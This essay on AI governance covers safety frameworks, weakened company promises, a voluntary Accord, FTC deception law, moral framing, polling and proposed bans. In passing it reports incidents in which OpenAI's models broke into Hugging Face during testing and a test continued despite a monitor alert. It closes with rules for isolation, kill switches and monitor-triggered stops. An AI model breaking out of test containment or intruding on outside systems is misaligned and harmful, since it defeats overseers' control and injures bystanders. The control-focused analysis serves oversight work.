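Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, marked the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports scores of between 8 and 35 per cent. Nearly all the frameworks failed to quantify how much risk the company would tolerate or to specify the capabilities at which it would pause development. These limits were central to what the companies had promised in Seoul, but a company could publish a framework by the deadline without setting them.

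The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, such as risk assessment, whistleblowing policies and openness. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it isn't a neutral publisher, but it didn't choose the grades.

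OpenAI could score 83 per cent in one study and C+ in another because the studies used different standards. Wang and her colleagues measured companies against their own promises, whereas SaferAI and the index measured them against what experts think adequate. A company that keeps undemanding promises can therefore score well by the first standard and less well by the second.

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published details of its safety testing only some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about such testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. If the promise was to the public, elected representatives were about as well placed as anyone to complain, but no court or agency had the job of deciding who was right.

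### Promises that companies later weakened

Companies can also change a promise before they have to break it. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis and a colleague gave as reasons that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. In the new principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for human rights, but it no longer ruled out any particular use.

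OpenAI has also made exceptions to its commitments. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, *Fortune* reported that the team had never come close to receiving that much. In April 2025 the company revised its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

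Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the hardest case, because the company took it more seriously than most. The 2023 version committed Anthropic to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the next level of security shortly before releasing the first model that needed it, so that the level no longer had to protect against certain employees who already had access to the systems holding the model weights. The third version, in February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to pausing regardless of what other companies did. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors went ahead would not have helped anyone.

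Kaplan reasons as company A does in the example once it notices that it is getting 2 while B gets 8. He may be right that a lone pause would have achieved little. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its promise to pause was valuable mainly because the company might keep it even when competition made that painful. Recruits and members of the public who had relied on the promise did not get to decide whether to release the company from it.

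Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that the policy always allowed for amendments and that the company published each new version openly. On that view, the policy stated current intentions and was never quite a promise. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that such policies are less valuable, because a company can revise its intentions just when outsiders most want it to be bound by them.

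In the same week, Anthropic refused to give up its limits on military use despite threats from the Pentagon, which shows that a company can keep a promise under pressure. Anthropic could keep these limits on its own, and they worked whether or not its rivals had any, but a pause would have done much less good unless its rivals joined in.

### The case for voluntary measures

Voluntary measures can at least be quick. The six companies signed the Accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, while the FRONTIER Act was still unfinished in December. A company can also change its tests as soon as engineers discover a new danger, without waiting for a legislature to amend a law. The Cato Institute, a research institute that favours limited government, praises the Accord on these grounds in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It likes that companies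 may choose auditors who don't need a government licence, and thinks that audits could reveal flaws before they cause harm.

The Cato Institute also worries about gaps in the Accord. A new frontier company that hasn't signed wouldn't have to follow it, and smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually govern them. The Accord also doesn't limit what the government may do to a company that falls short, so officials could punish a company they dislike, which is a plausible concern after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

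Voluntary government review has also grown piecemeal. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release. The Accord then turned to corporate self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

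The Accord has one advantage over the June system, which is that its controls also apply during training. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a review just before release could have come too late. The Accord's disadvantage is that the company hires the people who check those controls, whereas the government's evaluators don't work for the company.

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a self-regulation code called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside audits or penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members and found that members were improving more slowly than non-members. They suspected that some companies had joined to improve their reputations.

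American nuclear operators did better after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every plant and shows the ratings to the heads of the other companies. Insurers use the ratings too, so a bad one costs money. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute told the company's board that its management was at fault, and the two top executives soon left. Company heads could see who was cheating, and the regulator backed them with its power to close plants. The Accord's companies have agreed to meet regularly, but not to show one another their audits.

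The law may also make it harder for the companies to police one another. Crowell & Moring warn that joint meetings on standards could raise competition-law concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on pacing.

The best argument for voluntary measures may be that legislators copy them, as California did with safety frameworks in SB 53. thezvi's *The Week in AI Governance* noted in 2025 that companies that signed Europe's code of practice made their own commitments enforceable. Crowell & Moring also find many of the Accord's principles in the FRONTIER Act. A practice that companies have already tried is easier to write into law, because legislators know it is possible and opponents can't easily call it ruinous.

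A promise can also delay a law by making it seem less urgent. AI Central suspects that the signatories want Congress to copy the Accord, since they already follow most of its terms and newer competitors don't. The same promise could delay a law and later become its first draft.

### When a broken promise is deception

The Accord created no penalty, but a company that breaks its promise might still face one under an older law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Mehta, who once led responsible AI policy at Google, says that a company that publicly commits to something signals that it intends to do it, so the FTC can treat a failure to follow through as deceptive.

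The FTC can treat a company's broken promise as deceptive, but not every broken promise qualifies. Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC looks for a claim or omission that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and that is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC could most easily challenge a false statement about present practice. If a company advertises that independent auditors check its models but has no auditor, that might well matter to a hospital choosing a model. A promise about the future is harder to challenge because a company can honestly change its plans. The FTC would have a better case if the company never intended to keep the promise, or dropped it and let customers go on believing it. The wording "We believe each company should" is harder still to challenge. A company could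 also argue that "robust" is ordinary sales talk, like a café's claim to serve great coffee.

This gives companies a perverse incentive to make vague promises or none. A precise promise exposes them to legal action that a vague one mostly avoids, so a cautious lawyer will recommend vagueness. Microsoft, which didn't sign the Accord, made no promise under it that could deceive anyone.

The penalty for a first offence is also usually small. In 2014 the FTC accused Snapchat of deceiving users by promising that their messages would disappear, when recipients had simple ways to save them. The company paid no fine, but agreed to 20 years of independent privacy monitoring. Large penalties come when a company breaks an order it is already under. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. In the two-company example, this means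 F is close to zero for a first offence but can be very large for a second.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, whether or not the company made a promise. It has to show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. This could matter for people whose data a runaway model exposes, since they may never have read the company's promises.

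Much depends on whether the FTC wants to act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four officials who lead the task force overseeing the Accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force, with Ferguson among its leaders, adopted its charter in mid-October. AI Central reports that he has called the companies' safety campaign a way of shutting out competitors. That view might make him more willing to pursue the companies, but perhaps not for neglecting safety measures he considers anticompetitive.

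The day after the signing, the FTC disclosed that it was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they disclose incidents and contain their models. According to AI Central, the FTC planned to compel testimony from executives and from METR, which had reviewed several of the incidents. Compelled testimony could reveal a breach that a private audit had kept from the public, but it could also make auditors more careful about what they write down.

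The December deadlines should make the FTC's job a little easier. If a signatory has no external auditor in January 2027 but still cites the Accord to reassure customers, the agency could point to the missed deadline without having to decide what "robust" means.

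## How ethical framing affects opinion and law

People can agree on what an AI company did and still want very different laws. If a company promises an outside audit and never arranges one, the FTC may conclude that it misled its customers. A campaigner against superintelligence would say it endangered everyone alive, while some officials in Washington worry more that safety rules will help China.

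### Five frames

Ethical framing means presenting a policy question mainly as one of right and wrong, and so selecting which facts, duties and remedies seem relevant. In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that a frame defines a problem, identifies its cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. In arguments about AI, the cause is usually a culprit and the judgement usually concerns a victim. Five frames were common in 2025 and 2026:

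| Frame | Problem | Culprit | Victim | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human dignity** | Machines make decisions about people that people should make | Designers and owners who care only about efficiency | The person judged or replaced | Human decision-makers, rights of appeal, bans on some uses |
| **Human survival** | Nobody may be able to control far more capable AI | Companies that race each other | Everyone, including future generations | A pause, a ban or an international treaty |
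| **Fairness and present harms** | AI repeats old biases and takes jobs while others profit | Companies and employers that use it carelessly | Workers, minorities, people who live near data centres | Bias audits, labour protection, local consent |
| **National competition** | A rival country may take the lead | The rival, and regulators at home | The nation | Export controls, public investment, few domestic rules |
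| **Consumer protection** | Products injure or mislead people | The seller | Users, especially children | Liability, product tests, age limits |

National competition becomes an ethical frame when people argue that free countries have a duty not to let an authoritarian one win.

An ethical frame makes a remedy seem natural without showing that it would work. Anthropic's founders feared for human survival and concluded that a careful company should build frontier AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has the same fear and wants to ban superintelligence. They disagree about facts that the frame doesn't settle, such as whether anyone can stop the AI race.

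People who rely on a single ethical frame also tend to overlook some of those whom AI harms. Consumer law mainly protects buyers, but the organisations that AI models broke into in the summer of 2026 were bystanders. A campaigner who thinks only about extinction has little to offer someone refused a loan by a biased program.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics have complained since at least 2023 that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides this complaint into claims about the warnings' effects, such as increased hype and investment, and questions each one. ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, and the investment may then have caused the alarm. Even if the warnings did attract money, it wouldn't follow that people had stopped dealing with present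 harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the simplest version of the complaint, that people who read about extinction worry less about harms such as bias and misinformation. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Each participant read five headlines, with their opening lines, about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, or read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not differ between the groups.

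Headlines about extinction slightly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment the rating of AI's ability to cause them rose by 0.18. Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

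In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough that some differences will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. If reading about extinction does distract people from present harms, the effect is probably small.

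Hoes and Gilardi's finding applies to individual readers, who can easily worry about two problems at once. Investigating both is harder for a regulator with forty staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics who are concerned about those resources can accept everything Hoes and Gilardi found.

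### Which messages people find compelling

Campaigners want to know which message will get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Participants saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

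The researchers, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, conclude that existential risk is an ineffective theme for the public. Their method can't quite show that. Participants had to rank the messages, so one of the six themes had to come last even if all were persuasive, and the researchers didn't measure whether any message changed a participant's mind. Wording also affected the results, as a single message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme. The paper's abstract says extinction did worst in every group, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

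If the ranking is right, though, campaigners who fear extinction have a problem, because the messages that work best may lead to the wrong law. A voter who worries about her job may want retraining, and a parent may want age limits on chatbots. Neither would stop a model from escaping its developer's control. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that some remedies cover both kinds of harm. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to compulsory testing, outside audits and liability, which legislators could later extend to catastrophic risks. They admit that a campaign could instead produce only parental controls. That seems more likely unless somebody drafts the broader remedy before the anger fades.

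The summer's incidents may have changed which messages work. In July and August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the consultancy Engagious tested messages on focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then turned to future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to represent a country, but the result suggests that people will listen to a warning about catastrophe if it starts from something they already know about.

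Longer arguments can also have much larger effects than headlines. At the Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median estimate of the danger rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk and a conversation, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. However, the audience had chosen to come, and some may have given the answer they thought was expected.

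### Moral objections to AI

Some people's objections to AI hardly depend on evidence about its effects. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports four American studies of such objections. The first found about as much moral language in headlines about AI from 2018 to 2024 as in headlines about vaccines and genetically modified food. In the other three, between 6 and 44 per cent of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents gave answers typical of a moral conviction, such as that they would still object if the benefits were large. However, they usually gave practical reasons for their opposition. People who objected to one use of AI on moral grounds also tended to object to the others.

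The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days after their first survey and gave them a task in which using AI would help. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42 per cent less. The task can't have caused the moral attitude, because the attitude came first. But something else, such as a general dislike of technology companies, could have caused both the moral attitude and the lower use of AI.

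The study measured whether people use AI, and people who refuse to use it may have no opinion about a licensing law. An objection that people hold regardless of the benefits also isn't necessarily irrational. Most people would oppose selling votes even if the sale were proven to make both sides richer. Other research suggests that practical judgements also explain much of what people think about AI. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) describes a German study of 71 uses of AI, in which perceived risks and benefits accounted for most of the variation in how people valued each use, with benefits counting for more.

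### From survey answers to votes

For a message to change a law, its effect has to last, become important enough to influence somebody's vote, reach a legislator and survive lobbying. Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect only in the first few minutes. The shift they found, a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, might grow if people heard the message every week, or it might disappear within hours.

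Even large and stable majorities often fail to get a law. In June 2025, a five-country survey by Seismic, the campaign group that employs two of Trippenbach's team, found that the public ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Other polls showed most people wanted strong rules. When few voters care much about a subject, insiders have more influence over it. California's SB 53 lost its compulsory audits while most Americans favoured regulating AI.

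People with influence may also want different things from the general public. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that support for regulation was strong in all seven countries, but that people with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs gave safety less priority over innovation than everyone else did. Legislators mostly come from this group, as do many of the people who get to meet them.

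By the November 2026 midterms, AI had become important to many American voters. Nobody can say how much of the change came from ethical arguments, since electricity bills, lost jobs and the testing incidents also made AI matter more to them. Surveys are a better guide to which laws voters would accept than to which laws will pass.

### Dignity and "trustworthy AI" in European law

The clearest case of moral language becoming law comes from Europe. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines start with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They turn these into seven non-binding requirements for "trustworthy AI", including human oversight, transparency and technical robustness.

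More than 350 organisations then tried out a checklist based on the requirements. Drawing on their feedback, the Commission reported in a white paper of February 2020 that existing laws already covered several of the requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, filled much of this gap.

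Human oversight changed most between the guidelines and the Act. In the guidelines it was an aspiration, but Article 14 of the Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces, its user generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, which an inspector can check. Environmental and social well-being, another of the seven requirements, ended up mostly in voluntary codes of conduct.

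The word "dignity" appears mainly in the Act's preamble, which says that social scoring may violate the right to dignity. The article banning social scoring describes the forbidden practice without using the word. This is a sensible use of such a broad idea, because it explains why the rule exists and leaves the details to the article.

The guidelines probably influenced the content of the Act more than the decision to pass it. The EU's charter of fundamental rights already began with dignity, and European product law already had inspections and fines that legislators could borrow. The process has also been slow. The high-risk rules, including Article 14, now apply from December 2027, more than eight years after the experts finished the guidelines.

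*Magnifica humanitas* has had much less time to influence law. The AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all came before it, and it is hard to find a bill that credits it. A legislator whom the Pope convinced might well write in secular terms, and many other people were also asking for the measures he called for, including independent oversight. The encyclical's influence on legislators is therefore unproven, and may remain so even if it is real.

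### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill intended to protect human survival, on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

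The sponsors combined an argument about survival with an older complaint about the power of the rich. In the press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, they blame "oligarchs" and a handful of chief executives who write their own rules. This gives voters a familiar culprit, but it fits awkwardly with some of the bill's support, which came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

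The sponsors' documents show how hard it is to write a ban on something people fear but nobody has built. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains". The official summary covers AI that matches or exceeds them across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that today's frontier models meet the summary's definition, since they already match skilled people at many tasks. Courts would apply the bill's text, not either document, but the difference between "match" and "exceed" is important when prison is a possible penalty.

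The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even after the midterms, it would need the signature of a president who had just promised the opposite. So far, it has mainly made narrower proposals look moderate.

### "Super Intelligence"

The day before the bill appeared, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he also objected to the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound fake.

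A week later he signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes it as an attempt to improve public opinion, and cites a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. American voters' views of AI are largely negative. In the Institute for Family Studies' *the artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, 36 per cent called AI a big threat, 35 per cent called it concerning and only 8 per cent found it exciting.

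The order changed almost nothing in law. It gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that a federal statute already gave to artificial intelligence, although it also asks officials to propose a new definition for Congress, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The order could have a larger effect on the debate, whether or not Trump intended this, because a ban on "superintelligence" will sound absurd if the word comes to mean every chatbot and spam filter.

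The renaming has not gone smoothly, and some agencies still wrote "AI" in December, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Trump said on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people should be a little careful with it. He had signed the "morally binding" Accord on the same day as the renaming order. He seems willing to use moral language about AI as long as it is not made into law.

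### Federal moves against state laws

Competition with other countries has been the usual argument for stopping American states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that companies could not beat China while obeying fifty sets of rules. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". In July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

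That vote is some of the best evidence that ethical framing can affect a law, because the argument about children appealed to senators who would never have voted for AI regulation as such. Another cause of the result was that governors and state attorneys general of both parties had defended the states' right to make their own laws, and many senators agreed with them.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order, which said that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. It set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws that the administration considered onerous. Borrowing from consumer protection, it also asked the FTC to explain when a state law that makes an AI model change truthful answers would force a company to deceive people. The language that supports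 a rule against misleading customers can therefore also support an attack on a state's rule against discrimination. But the order promised that the national law it recommended to Congress would not override state child-safety laws, so Blackburn's side of the argument had some influence.

### Pacing as seen from Beijing and Washington

Dario Amodei presented his September essay on pacing as a matter of human survival, but Chinese state media treated it as a move in national competition. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). China Daily compared the companies of Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It wrote that the three men wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors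 enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

State newspapers have obvious reasons to say this, but the essay's proposal to keep advanced chips out of China gave them something to cite. In Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*, the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang points out that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the gap. The researcher Liu Shaoshan adds in the same report that describing AI as decisive for national security makes a company look like strategic infrastructure and raises its valuation. Amodei's critics in America had made much the same complaint.

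Chinese officials acknowledged the danger, though the two sides disagreed more about who was to blame for it. On 14 September, the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body published a framework warning that AI was moving towards recursive self-improvement and that its speed and direction might exceed human control. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* notes that Amodei's essay cited the same process. China Daily called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone.

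In Washington, the competition frame led officials to reject pacing for the opposite reason. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that America would lose its lead under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the companies held accountable but thought it important to stay ahead of China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese experts who concluded that Amodei and these officials shared the aim of containing China. The experts understated a real disagreement, since Amodei wanted legal limits that Johnson rejected. But the article does show a drawback of arguing for safety and national advantage together. Amodei's appeal to national advantage made his case for safety less believable in Beijing, though he may have needed it to get a hearing in Washington.

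### Polarisation

Moral language can make compromise harder. In 2017 the political scientist Timothy Ryan reported that people who hold a political view as a moral conviction are less willing to compromise on it. Someone who thinks that building superintelligence is wrong might therefore reject a law that only delays it.

So far AI has divided American voters less than most political subjects. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, polled 1,007 likely voters and tested several wordings of some questions. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) calls the differences between the parties negligible. In the same poll, 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans thought the industry needed guardrails, and 72 per cent of each wanted compulsory safety tests before release, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political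 Party*. A sponsor that favours stricter rules may choose questions likely to show support for them, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center also found bipartisan concern about AI in a 2026 survey, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people on the left and right preferred the same kind of rules.

This agreement may not last once politicians compete over it. Sanders attacks oligarchs, while Trump, according to Giella, has said that anyone who doesn't use the term "Super Intelligence" is "the enemy". Advocates can lower the risk by appealing to more than one set of moral values. In 2013 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that describing pollution as contamination, and not only as harm, greatly reduced the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. Supporters of compulsory AI tests could similarly talk about protecting families as well as holding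 companies to account.

Some people also think moral language is needed to get a question discussed at all. In a comment on the psychologist Michael Inzlicht's newsletter, a reader complains that prominent critics answered the encyclical by warning about government, calling the Vatican provincial or describing the encyclical as a bid for status. The reader says none of them engaged with what the Pope had asked. The reader suggests building better forums for moral questions, which seems wiser than asking people to stop raising them.

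### Hidden costs and borrowed authority

People who argue for a policy by appealing to human dignity or the survival of the species can easily forget to mention its downsides, because any downside seems minor by comparison. For example, a pause on AI might delay a medicine that patients need, and some could die waiting for it, though their dignity matters too.

Voters can support rules even when told about the drawbacks. Lundgren and Tallberg showed participants pairs of imaginary regulations that differed in their aim, in whether government or companies were in charge, and in whether they were national or international. Aiming at safety rather than innovation made a regulation 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, about four times the effect of either other feature. This is a clear preference for safety, but far from an absolute one. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means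 Falling Behind China)*, Change Research's February 2026 poll of 1,741 registered voters, found that people chose rules even when the question said that America might lose its lead. Campaigners for regulation therefore have little to gain by hiding its drawbacks.

People who speak for "humanity" have rarely asked most people what they want, which is a real problem because opinion differs between countries. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the preference for safety was modest in India and too small in China to rule out chance. Brazilian respondents slightly preferred that technology companies regulate themselves, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones. A treaty that claimed to express what people everywhere want would match opinion in Germany better than in Brazil. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) makes a stronger criticism, that the industry's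 elites cultivate alarm about AI and use it as a weapon. That may be true of some executives, but it doesn't explain the warnings of academics, or of Jacob Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares.

Every policy imposes somebody's values, and leaving companies unregulated imposes the companies' values. Critics can reasonably ask for a procedure that lets people who disagree object and sometimes win.

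### From a principle to a checkable duty

Ethical principles are often too vague to enforce. Leo XIV and Andy Burnham both say that people must keep control of AI. Hardly anyone disagrees, partly because it would be so hard to prove that anyone had broken the rule. When OpenAI's staff let a test continue despite a monitor's alert on 27 June, the company could have sincerely said that humans were in control.

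A legislator who wants to enforce the principle has to decide who must do what, by when, how an outsider could check, and what happens if they don't. For companies that test a model's hacking ability, the result might be:

1. Before each test, the developer tries to reach the internet from the test machines, and records the result. If the connection works and the test was meant to be isolated, the test may not start.
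2. A named employee on duty must be able to stop every running copy of the model within ten minutes. An independent evaluator checks this every three months in an unannounced drill.
3. If a monitor flags suspicious activity, the test stops automatically. It may resume only when a second named employee, who does not work on the test, has given written reasons.
4. The developer tells the regulator, and the owner of any outside system that the model entered, within 72 hours of finding out.
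5. A developer that breaks any of these rules pays a fine, which doubles if it has altered the records.

The first rule would probably have caught the live connection in Anthropic's tests. The third would have interrupted OpenAI's test on 27 June and, if somebody had restarted it, left a document for investigators.

Writing the duty still requires moral judgement. Ten minutes is only an example, and a legislator who chose two minutes or an hour would be deciding how much risk to accept in return for cheaper testing. A company could also pass every drill while building a model that nobody should build. That is a good reason to keep the vague principle in the opening of the statute, as the EU did with dignity. If an engineer finds a way to obey all five rules without keeping anyone in control, a judge can look to the principle to see what the rules were for.
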